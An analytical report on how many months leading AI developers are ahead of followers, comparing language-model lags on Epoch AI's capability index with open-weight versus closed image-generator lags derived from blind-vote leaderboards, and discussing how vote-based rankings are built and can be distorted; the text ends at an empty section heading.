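# Lead times in image, video and speech generation compared with language models

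## What a lead is and how large it is among language models

Image, video and speech generators are AI systems that produce pictures, clips and spoken audio, usually from a written description or script. They developed alongside language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies such as Google, OpenAI and China's Alibaba build both. Researchers who track language models often measure how many months the best developers are ahead of the rest. Applying this measure to image, video and speech generators takes some care, partly because they work differently from language models and partly because people use the word "lead" to mean several things.

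### How the generators work

Image generators turn text prompts into pictures, and many can also edit a picture the user supplies. Video generators make clips, often a few seconds long, from a prompt or a starting image, and newer ones add sound. Speech systems include synthesis, which turns text into a voice, recognition, which turns a recording into text, and live conversation systems, which listen and answer quickly enough for a spoken exchange.

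A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and the model does not go back to change earlier tokens.

Most image and video generators use diffusion instead. To train a diffusion model, the developer takes a real picture and mixes in random noise in a known amount:

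noisy picture = *a* × picture + *b* × noise

Here *a* shrinks and *b* grows until only noise is left. The model receives the noisy picture, the noise level and a caption, and estimates the noise. The developer added that noise and so knows what it is, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it and removes some, typically repeating this a few dozen times. Each step changes the whole picture, and the broad layout appears before the fine texture. For video, the model treats a block of frames together, which helps objects keep their shape from one frame to the next but means a clip takes far more computation than a still.

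The methods of language models overlap with those of image and speech generators. Some image generators predict image tokens one after another, much as a language model does, and many speech synthesisers predict tokens of sound.

How outputs can be checked matters more for measuring leads than how the models work. Unlike a mathematics problem, a picture of a harbour at dusk has no correct answer, so rankings of generators rely on preference ratings, which summarise blind votes between pairs of outputs. Speech recognition is an exception, since a tester can count the wrong words by comparing the output with a correct transcript.

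### Leads in months and leads in points

A lead is how much earlier one developer or group reaches a given level of quality than another. The follower's lag is the same interval. A gap in points is the difference in quality on a given date. On a chart of quality over time with two rising curves, a lead is the horizontal distance between them and a gap in points is the vertical distance.

The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a leader gains 6 points in the year before the table below begins, 14 in year 1 and none in year 2.

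| Date | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 12 |
| January, year 2 | 120 | 112 | 8 | 7 |
| January, year 3 | 120 | 116 | 4 | 15 |

Over year 1, the follower falls further behind in points but gets closer in months, because the leader was improving so fast that it had passed the follower's new level of 112 only seven months earlier. Over year 2, the leader does not improve. The follower halves the gap in points, but its lag in months doubles because the leader had passed the follower's new level of 116 in September of year 1.

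Published comparisons often give only the vertical gap. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. It put the gap between the best closed model (available only through its developer's app or paid interface) and the best open-weight model (whose trained parameters anyone can download) at 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. Without that, the increase from 0.5% to 3.3% doesn't show whether open-weight developers fell further behind in time or got closer.

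### One scale for language models

Language models rarely all take the same tests, and a test that separated the best models two years ago may now give every one of them nearly full marks. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives a plain account of it. Each model has one unknown number, its capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which governs how sharply scores rise around that point. In the usual form of such a model,

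expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 about 88%. Fitting the index means finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores. A model can get a rating even if many of its test scores are missing, and nobody has to set each test's weight by hand.

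The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Other ratings shift as new results come in. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had a rating of 159.4 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data and 161.7 in the 1 September data, so lags computed from different editions do not match exactly.

The time that one point on the index represents has changed. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, with the arrival of the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), against 6 points a year for models without that training. One point therefore represents 26 days of progress at the faster of these two speeds, which are shown in the table above, and two months at the slower. The 90% interval around GPT-5.5 Pro's rating runs from 159.0 to 164.9, which is about five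 months of progress at the faster speed. A lag of four or five months between two individual models is therefore close to the smallest the index can detect.

### Backward lag and time unmatched

A follower's backward lag is the number of months since a leader first released a model rated at least as high. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Epoch AI rates at 157.3. OpenAI first exceeded that rating with GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released on 5 March and is rated 158.6. Its GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, is rated 156.2. Kimi K3's backward lag is therefore 4.4 months.

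This convention tends to understate the lead, because models arrive in steps and GPT-5.4 Pro was already better than Kimi K3 at its release. scaling01 therefore gives a range, from 4.4 months when measured from the leader's model just above Kimi K3 to 5.3 months when measured from the one just below. Fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' models gave 6.1 months, but scaling01 used a preliminary rating of 155.5 for Kimi K3 in that calculation. Trend lines treat leader and follower alike, but they also smooth away any real jump, which is what Moonshot's admirers thought they were seeing.

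Time unmatched is the number of months a leading model has gone without any follower reaching its rating. In the scores of 1 September 2026, no Chinese model had reached GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6, so that model had gone unmatched by Chinese developers for 5.9 months. This figure is a minimum, because it will keep growing until a Chinese model reaches that rating.

The two measures can differ considerably even after the follower matches the leader's model. OpenAI released o3, rated 147.1, in April 2025. Chinese developers matched it 9.4 months later, in January 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, rated 148.2. Kimi K2.5 also surpassed o3's stronger variant, o3-pro. The first American model rated at least as high was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so Kimi K2.5's backward lag is only 5.7 months. Using the first measure for one medium and the second for another would create a spurious difference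 between them.

Waiting times for models that nobody has matched yet are forecasts. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched that April, by March 2027. That would be a wait of 11 months (90% band about 9 to 14), roughly twice Kimi K3's backward lag.

The choice of scale matters at least as much as the choice of measure. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score for language models, gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. scaling01 puts Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index. But early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, put it below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. An earlier case shows the same pattern. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) computes backward lags on the Artificial Analysis index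 and finds that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The same model is 6.9 months behind on the ECI, where the newest model it matches is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.

A short backward lag is also weak evidence of how close a model is to the best one. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, as yaroslavvb points out.

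### Companies, countries, open weights and release dates

"How far ahead are they?" can refer to at least four different gaps, and the language-model figures for them do not agree.

The gaps between individual companies are the least stable, and an "American lead" is the lead of whichever American company is in front that month. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, which Epoch AI rates at 157.7, a level OpenAI had passed 2.8 months earlier. Twelve days later Anthropic took first place with Claude Fable 5, rated at 162.5, less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro and well within the margin of error. Google's best-rated model in the September data, Gemini 3.7 Flash, came out on 13 August with a rating of 157.1 and a backward lag of 5.3 months behind OpenAI. That is longer than the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so on this index Google, one of the richest American developers, trailed its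 American rivals by more than Moonshot did. However, Google's Flash models are its smaller and cheaper line, and the last large Gemini in the data dates from February.

The most careful estimates are of the gap between open-weight and closed models. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of about three months since January 2023. The computed figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024 and stayed level until OpenAI's first reasoning models arrived that September.

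In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of the year and found a lag of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day, it looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To test for significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

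That test is generous, and when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher rating outright, the lag rose to six months. Similarly, at 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Six months is the better figure to compare with a backward lag, which also requires a rating at least as high. The rise from three months to four doesn't establish that the gap widened, because four months lies inside the earlier interval and the October analysis averaged over levels of the index, while the May analysis averaged over days.

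Epoch AI gives two reasons why its May figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public tests, and closed developers do not always release their best models. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's dated list of its work on the subject, shows no newer general estimate up to 29 October 2026, only lags for particular skills, such as six to seven months in cybersecurity. It also includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. This lag is the relevant one for somebody with a single graphics card, since few people can run an open model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

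Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American. Epoch AI measured the lag on each day as the time since the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, and treated scores within one point as equal.

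Epoch AI remarks that this gap closely resembles the one between open-weight and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Yet the Chinese gap is seven months, twice the 3.5 months for open-weight models. Part of the difference must come from the matching rules. Another part comes from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which temporarily closed the open-weight gap but not the Chinese one. Some Chinese models are also closed, since Alibaba has kept its largest Qwen models behind a paid interface. Treating "Chinese" and "open-weight" as the same group often works for language models, but it may not for video or speech.

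The later scores allow a rough update. The same day-by-day method gives a lag of 7.1 months on 15 July 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the best Chinese model. Kimi K3 came out the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September, with no better Chinese model in the data, it had risen to 5.9 months. The lag will nearly always look shorter than usual on the day the follower makes a big release and longer than usual the day before.

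Lags like these also reflect the pace the leader actually kept. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for policy is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down. Some of Chinese models' capabilities come from domestic chips, talent and data, and some from the United States, through smuggled chips or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If the American contribution is large, a slower leader would also slow its followers, and the lags measured so far would be a poor guide to what happens next.

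The last kind of gap is between a model's first demonstration and its public release. It involves only one developer, but it can distort all the other comparisons. Epoch AI's records date o3's first publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Mythos Preview could be given any of three dates. Anthropic's staff had access to a version from 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 takes to be a smaller model derived from it, reached the public on 9 June. The first and last of these dates are three and a half months apart, nearly as long as the open-weight lag.

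scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's rating at 161, with a range from 158 to 166, and uses the April date because it is unclear whether the February version was the same model. If it was, Anthropic had that capability in-house about two months before GPT-5.5 Pro became the first publicly released model to reach the same level. Lags measured from public releases would then be too short by up to two months, at least for that stretch of 2026. Scaling01 suspects a further month for the more thorough safety testing that American developers do before release, though without offering a measurement.

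## How blind votes rank image, video and speech models

To calculate a backward lag, a researcher needs each model's release date and its rating on a common scale. For image, video and speech generators, these ratings come mostly from people's votes, because no automatic score has proved a good substitute.

Researchers have tried several automatic scores. FID compares the statistics of a batch of generated pictures with those of real ones, and CLIPScore uses a second model to measure how well a picture fits its caption. Jiang, Ku and colleagues argue in *GenAI Arena* that such scores do not adequately capture subjective qualities like beauty. They opened a voting site in 2024 and tested whether AI models that can process images could predict its votes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was right 49% of the time on average across image generation, image editing and video. Newer models may well do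 better, but the main leaderboards still rely on human votes.

### From votes to ratings

Two organisations run the best-known leaderboards. Arena, a public voting site formerly called LMArena, lets visitors write their own prompts, while the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis writes the prompts itself. According to Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, two models receive the same prompt, and a screened evaluator sees both pictures side by side. The evaluator gets short hints about what the prompt tests, must look at each picture for a minimum time, and learns the models' names only after voting. Artificial Analysis puts the pictures in random order, which helps prevent a preference for one side from skewing the votes. Voters in one type of language-model session on Arena favoured the answer on the left, and Arena now corrects for this, according to its *Leaderboard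 Changelog* (2026).

For speech, a mostly paid panel listens to two clips of the same text and must choose one. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* includes a step that equalises loudness so that louder clips don't have an advantage. The company keeps one leaderboard for models using the voices their developers offer, and another for models that all clone the same recorded voices, eight of them in English, so that a listener's preference for one actor doesn't decide the vote.

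The boards turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in games and sport. It gives each model a single number and assumes that

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here *d* is model A's rating minus model B's, and *P* is the share of votes that A should win against B.

| Gap in points | Share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
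| 20 | 53% |
| 117 | 66% |
| 242 | 80% |
| 400 | 91% |

A gap of 117 points sounds large, but voters would still prefer the lower-rated model's output one time in three.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula. In their online form, a player's rating changes after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. The boards instead fit all the votes at once, choosing the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. They maximise the sum of *w* × log *P* over all ordered pairs of models, where *w* is the number of times the first model in the pair beat the other. This method can compare two models even if voters never saw them paired. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, each gap is about 70 points. A should then be about 141 points above C and win 69% of the votes between them. This assumes that quality can be measured on a single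 scale, which is only roughly true if A is good at portraits and C at posters.

The fit determines only the differences between ratings, so each board has to choose a reference point. Artificial Analysis sets FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, at 1000. Arena uses a different scale, so ratings from the two boards can't be compared directly.

Each rating comes with a confidence interval because another sample of votes would have given a slightly different number. If two equally good models meet 1,000 times, chance can easily move either model's share of the votes by 3 percentage points, or about 22 rating points. With 10,000 votes, that falls to about 7 rating points. Arena's text-to-video board of 6 March 2026 listed two Google models at 1381 ± 16 and 1378 ± 14, and an OpenAI model at 1367 ± 9 (Arena, 2026). It gave the top model a possible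 rank from first to sixth, so those votes did not show whether Google or OpenAI was ahead. The real uncertainty is probably a little larger than such intervals suggest. Artificial Analysis warns that its own intervals treat every vote as independent, although one evaluator's votes may resemble each other.

Some entries are also marked "preliminary". Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may test unreleased models anonymously, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. If those votes predate the release, the score stays preliminary until enough new ones arrive. A preliminary score can therefore rest on many votes. A February 2026 copy of the image board in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* shows xAI's Grok Imagine with the mark after 11,585 votes. Early scores do change. On 5 May 2026, Arena revised the score of OpenAI's GPT Image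 2, released the month before, to reflect votes from its full user base.

### From ratings to months

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* of 29 September 2026 lists the ratings and release months of 165 models, which is enough to calculate a backward lag. FLUX.2 [dev], released in November 2025, has a rating of 1000. The earliest closed model rated 1000 or higher is OpenAI's GPT Image 1, released in April 2025 and rated 1010, so FLUX.2 [dev] was seven months behind closed models.

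The intervals on this board are fairly narrow when converted to months of progress. OpenAI's best rating rose from 1010 in April 2025 to 1195 in September 2026, or about 11 points a month. At that rate, a typical interval of ± 9 points spans less than two months of progress, compared with about five for the ECI's interval around GPT-5.5 Pro. Because the board gives only the month of each release, a lag can be off by nearly another month.

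A lag can still depend heavily on one old model. If GPT Image 1 were missing from the table, the search would stop at Seedream 4.0, which the Chinese company ByteDance released in September 2025, and the lag of FLUX.2 [dev] would shrink from seven months to two. The method therefore needs complete coverage of older models, which isn't guaranteed on these boards. Artificial Analysis removes models that it no longer maintains or that have too few votes. Riverflow 2.0 was fourth on an earlier edition of its image board but is absent from the September table.

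Old and new models also need comparable settings. Artificial Analysis generates every image at 1024 × 1024 pixels or shrinks it to that size, and otherwise uses the developer's default settings. For video, it also fixes the resolution, frame rate and length, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Developers sometimes change a model without renaming it, which would link the updated model's quality to the original release date. The speech leaderboards guard against this by listing a material update as a new entry with no votes.

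The remaining assumption is that the ratings stay on one stable scale. Backward lags depend on this less than gaps in points do, because their calculation uses only the order of the ratings and the release dates. If a board added 100 points to every model or doubled every gap, each lag would stay the same. Lags change when models swap places, as many did in the summer of 2026.

### The re-ranking of Cosmos3

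On 21 June 2026, the highest-ranked open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* was Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic), which the chipmaker NVIDIA had released in May. It was fifth overall. By 29 September it had fallen to 48th, a drop larger than the margin of error, and eight other open-weight models ranked above it. One of them was FLUX.2 [dev], released in November 2025, though its seven-point lead over NVIDIA's model was within the margin of error.

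The change increased Cosmos3's lag from five months to 13. In June, the earliest closed model rated at least as high was OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, from December 2025. In September, it was GPT Image 1, from April 2025.

New competition explains only a small part of this. Of the 47 models ranked above Cosmos3 in September, 13 came out in July or later. The ratings of June's top five also show that Artificial Analysis didn't merely change the scale.

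| Model | 21 June 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 1339 | 1171 | −168 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 1265 | 1105 | −160 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 (HiDream) | 1265 | 1020 | −245 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 1255 | 1124 | −131 |
| Cosmos3-Super, agentic (NVIDIA) | 1230 | 993 | −237 |

Nano Banana 2 overtook GPT Image 1.5, and HiDream's model went from a tie with GPT Image 1.5 to 85 points below it. A new reference point would have lowered all five scores by the same amount, and stretching the scale would have kept the models in order, so neither explains these changes.

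Artificial Analysis has changed who votes and on which prompts. In June, according to its *Cosmos Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis*, the ratings came from millions of responses by users of its public voting page. The company now uses private evaluators it has screened and counts only votes on a new set of prompts, so the old public votes no longer count. It was already listing models in the new order on 21 September, so the switch happened in the three months before that date.

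The new prompts cover ten kinds of use, including advertising, floor plans and interface designs. They test abilities such as rendering small text or counting objects correctly. Every month the company retires prompts on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance.

Because the voters and prompts changed together, we can't tell from the two tables how much each contributed. Arena offers some evidence about prompts alone. In early 2026 it removed about 15% of the prompts on its image board as noise, such as requests for a written CV or a video. Strong models then rose and weak ones fell. If one model would win 80% of the votes against another but 15% of votes are coin tosses, it receives only about 76%, and a true gap of 242 points shrinks to about 196. Removing noise widens the gaps but does not by itself reverse them. Models swapped places on Artificial Analysis's board,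 so the new prompts or voters there must have rewarded different qualities.

Cosmos3 may have been especially sensitive to the prompts because its "agentic" entry combines a model with a helper that rewrites the user's request. *Cosmos 3 Super Omnimodal Generation Across Image, Video, and Action*, a page from fal, which hosts the model, describes the helper as turning a simple prompt into structured detail. That would help most with short, vague requests, and less with prompts that already specify a layout. In September the agentic entry was only seven points above the plain version of Cosmos3, which fits this explanation, but without the plain version's June rating it remains a guess. Hosting is another possible explanation. In August Arena replaced its own Cosmos3 scores, which came from fal's service, with scores from the models' native service. Artificial Analysis also discards votes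 on a model's earlier outputs when the model moves to a new host.

The June board recorded what visitors to a website liked, and the September board recorded what screened evaluators preferred on a broad range of mostly professional tasks. The September board is the better guide to leads, in months, among models people use for work. The eight-month swing between the two boards is several times larger than the sampling error, so lags from June and September are not comparable.

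### Private testing and selective publication

The best-known criticism of vote-based boards concerns language models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million votes from Arena's chatbot board. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on that board. The team found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that developers were allowed to publish only their best result. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates a rating even if all the variants are equally good. To demonstrate the noise, the team submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

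Arena pointed out in *Our response* that the intervals around those two scores overlap, so the difference was ordinary chance. It also rejected the team's simulation, which assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and said that fresh votes would remove it. A rough check supports Arena's estimate. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average, which is little more than a month of progress on the September image board.

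But Arena's estimate accounts only for luck, and real variants also differ from each other. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the winner may be the version that best suits Arena's visitors, and new votes from the same visitors would not correct that. They cite Llama 4 as an example. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta had not made it clear enough that the version it entered was customised for human preference. Arena then added the downloadable version separately.

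Unequal access to data could especially bias comparisons between closed and open-weight models. Singh and colleagues estimated that 61% of the board's data went to developers of closed models, and found that training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that an AI judge scores that test, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. It also said that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, but this still favors large companies, which have more variants to test.

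Nearly all the evidence comes from chatbots, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to image and video boards. The preliminary marks show that developers test unreleased image models on Arena too. Arena's policy of April 2026 still allows several private variants, but Arena now publishes a list of retired models, and a developer who offers a model there before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena and release versions are identical. Artificial Analysis relies on changing its prompts every month and says that nobody can overfit a rotating set. A developer could still train for the published list of uses and abilities, which stays the same.

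### Taste, sound, refusals and easy prompts

*Why machines will still not rule the world*, a critique of AI benchmarks from October 2026, makes the broader objection that preference boards measure how persuasive an output is to typical users on typical requests, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. This objection is weaker for pictures than for chatbots, since a person who wants an attractive poster can fairly judge whether it is attractive, but it is stronger for floor plans and diagrams, which can look good and still be wrong.

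An image model's rank for a particular purpose can differ from its overall rank. On Arena's image board of 28 January 2026, GPT Image 1.5 was generally first, but Google's Nano Banana Pro ranked higher for 3D imaging. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall and sixth for portraits. The lead in image generation can therefore differ by type of customer.

Direct comparisons between votes and expert or task-based judgements are scarce. HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released* reports an evaluation by a group that distrusts voting sites as prone to bias. The evaluation found that Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fell short, and Artificial Analysis's voters also ranked it poorly, at 164th of 165 models in September. But two methods can easily agree on such a weak model and still rank the best models differently.

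For video, The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026) tested four closed generators with nine prompts for traditional and popular dances: OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kuaishou's Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3. The journalists found fewer and milder faults than in late 2024. Nine prompts are too few to settle a close ranking, but they can show improvement across the whole field, which ratings miss when they only compare models with each other.

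Artificial Analysis also checks speech models more strictly, with a pronunciation test alongside its blind vote. Every model reads the same sentences, and at least three reviewers judge nearly every clip. The sentences include email addresses, measurements like 6'2", and words with two pronunciations, such as "wound", which can mean an injury or be the past tense of "wind". A voice can be pleasant enough to win votes and still misread an email address, so a company choosing a voice for its telephone line needs both scores.

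Resolution seems to matter little to voters. On Arena's February 2026 image board, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image that produces larger pictures scored 1237, and the standard version scored 1233, with intervals of ± 5. High-resolution models therefore probably lose few votes because of Artificial Analysis's fixed picture size, although the difference in resolution would matter for printing large posters.

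Sound is harder to separate from picture quality. CodeSOTA (2026), a site that summarises leaderboards, puts great weight on the 124-point lead that Google's Veo 3.1 with sound had over Veo 3 without it on Arena. That lead corresponds to winning 67% of votes, but Veo 3.1 is also a newer model, so sound accounts for an unknown part of it. Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by rating silent and sound-enabled video separately, though its two boards can have different leaders.

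Refusals cause a similar problem. Some developers block prompts involving celebrities, violence or copyrighted characters. If a board counts a refusal as a defeat, it penalises caution. A model that refuses 5% of prompts but otherwise equals its rival would win 47.5% of votes and lose about 17 points, equivalent to a month and a half at the pace of the September image board. If the board drops those comparisons, it rates the model only on the prompts the model accepts. Neither Artificial Analysis's image method nor Arena's evaluation policy includes a rule for refusals.

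As generators improve, easy prompts also stop separating them. When two pictures of a cat on a sofa both look perfect, the vote is close to a coin toss, and many such votes bring the models' ratings closer together. Artificial Analysis therefore retires prompts that no longer distinguish strong models from weak ones. As a result, its board increasingly measures performance on hard requests. A trailing model might be a year behind on those and already level on the ordinary pictures that most people ask for.

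## Image generation: closed leaders and open-weight followers

On 29 September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 was the highest-rated open-weight image model on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, about ten months behind the closed models. In late 2022 the lag was close to zero. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish lags, so the lags below, in months, are original calculations from the ratings and release months in its September table.

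### Calculating the open-weight lag

Qwen-Image-2.1 has a rating of 1035, and its backward lag runs from the first closed model to reach that level. That was Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025 with a rating of 1100, so the lag to September 2026 is ten months. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 had fallen short with 1010 in April 2025, as had ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 with 1028 that September.

Each rating has an error of about ±9 points. The difference between two ratings has an error of √(9² + 9²), or about 13 points, so models less than 13 points apart may be equally good. Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image-2.1 are that close. If they are equally good, the lag is 12 months.

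The table applies the same steps to the main open-weight models since 2022. The low end of each range requires the closed model to be clearly better than the open-weight one, while the high end only requires it to be close enough that the two may be level. The last column gives the share of votes that the open-weight model should win against the best closed model available in its release month.

| Open-weight model | Released | Rating | First closed model at that level | Lag in months | Range | Votes against best closed model |
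|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Dec 2022 | 548 | None yet | 0 | 0–3 | 51% |
| Playground v2.5 | Feb 2024 | 776 | DALL·E 3, Sep 2023 | 5 | 2–5 | 36% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Aug 2024 | 841 | Midjourney v6, Dec 2023 | 8 | 8 | 43% |
| Qwen Image | Aug 2025 | 888 | FLUX.1 [pro], Aug 2024 | 12 | 8–12 | 33% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Sep 2025 | 944 | GPT Image 1, Apr 2025 | 5 | 5 | 38% |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Nov 2025 | 1000 | GPT Image 1, Apr 2025 | 7 | 7 | 36% |
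| Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | Jun 2026 | 1011 | Seedream 4.0, Sep 2025 | 9 | 9–14 | 28% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Sep 2026 | 1035 | Nano Banana Pro, Nov 2025 | 10 | 10–12 | 28% |

The ranges are uneven because the closed models improved in jumps. Ideogram 4.0 is one point above GPT Image 1, which cuts its lag from 14 months to nine. But FLUX.1 [dev] would still be eight months behind if it were 30 points better.

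The lag grows between releases, as it does for language models. From January to May 2026, no open-weight model beat FLUX.2 [dev], and the lag rose from nine months to 13, averaging 11. Epoch AI's stricter count for language models was six months over the same period. However, the comparison depends on GPT Image 1 ranking above FLUX.2 [dev], which scores 1000, just below GPT Image 1's interval of 1001 to 1019. If FLUX.2 [dev] were slightly better than GPT Image 1, the average for images would also be six months.

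### Rivalling closed models in 2022 and 2024

People have said that open image models rival closed ones since August 2022, when the British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which ran on home computers. The September table supports the claim for 2022, with a short delay. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released that October, is 87 points below OpenAI's DALL·E 2. Version 2.1, released two months later, is six points above DALL·E 2, a difference well within the margin of error.

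The two models in that parity would now each lose to GPT Image 2.5, the September leader, in about 98% of votes. The parity also depends on which date is used for DALL·E 2. The table uses September 2022, when OpenAI opened it to everyone, but OpenAI announced it in April. Counting from the announcement, Stable Diffusion took eight months to catch up.

By 2024 the claim had become weaker. Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*, which introduced the board with its first 45,000 votes, asked whether open-source models were on a par with proprietary ones. In the early standings, reported in *Image Generators in the Arena*, Midjourney v6 was first, winning 71% of its matches, and Stable Diffusion 3 was second with 67%. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 HD was a distant third, barely ahead of Playground v2.5, an open-weight model from the American company Playground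 AI. An open model had thus caught up with OpenAI, but OpenAI was no longer the leader. The 2026 voters agree, rating Playground v2.5 and DALL·E 3 level at 776 and Midjourney v6 higher by 98 points.

Stability AI did not openly release its best version of Stable Diffusion 3, so the model is weaker evidence for open models than it could have been. The September table lists Stable Diffusion 3 Large, rated 838, as closed. In June 2024 Stability AI released the weights of the smaller Medium version, rated 720, which was worse than Playground v2.5.

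Open-weight models came closer that August, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in several versions. The closed FLUX.1 [pro] was the best image model of the time by the September ratings, and the downloadable FLUX.1 [dev] is expected to win 43% of votes against it. FLUX.1 [dev] was also level, within the error, with Midjourney v6.1, released only a month earlier. Its lag is eight months only because voters now prefer Midjourney's older v6 to v6.1, by 27 points. Open models therefore rivalled closed ones in the summer of 2024, in the sense that many viewers would have had trouble choosing between them.

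The lag then grew for a while even though the closed models were hardly improving. The best closed rating rose by 41 points between December 2023 and December 2024. GPT Image 1 added another 95 in April 2025. Alibaba's first Qwen Image, released in August 2025, was level with FLUX.1 [pro], then a year old, and 122 points behind GPT Image 1. A month later HunyuanImage 3.0, from the Chinese company Tencent, cut the lag to five months.

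Since then open-weight models have lost ground by either measure. Between November 2025 and September 2026 the best open-weight rating rose by 35 points and the best closed one by 95. The lag grew from seven months to ten, and the open-weight model's expected share of votes fell from 36% to 28%. An open model still wins often enough that a casual user may be happy with it, but few people comparing the two carefully would call it the rival it was in 2024.

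Part of this lag comes from developers keeping their best models closed. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [flex] scores 27 points above the open FLUX.2 [dev]. Alibaba's closed Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro scores 53 points above Qwen-Image-2.1, which came out two months later. If Alibaba had published the Pro model's weights in July 2026, the open-weight lag would have been eight months at that time.

### Missing models and disagreeing boards

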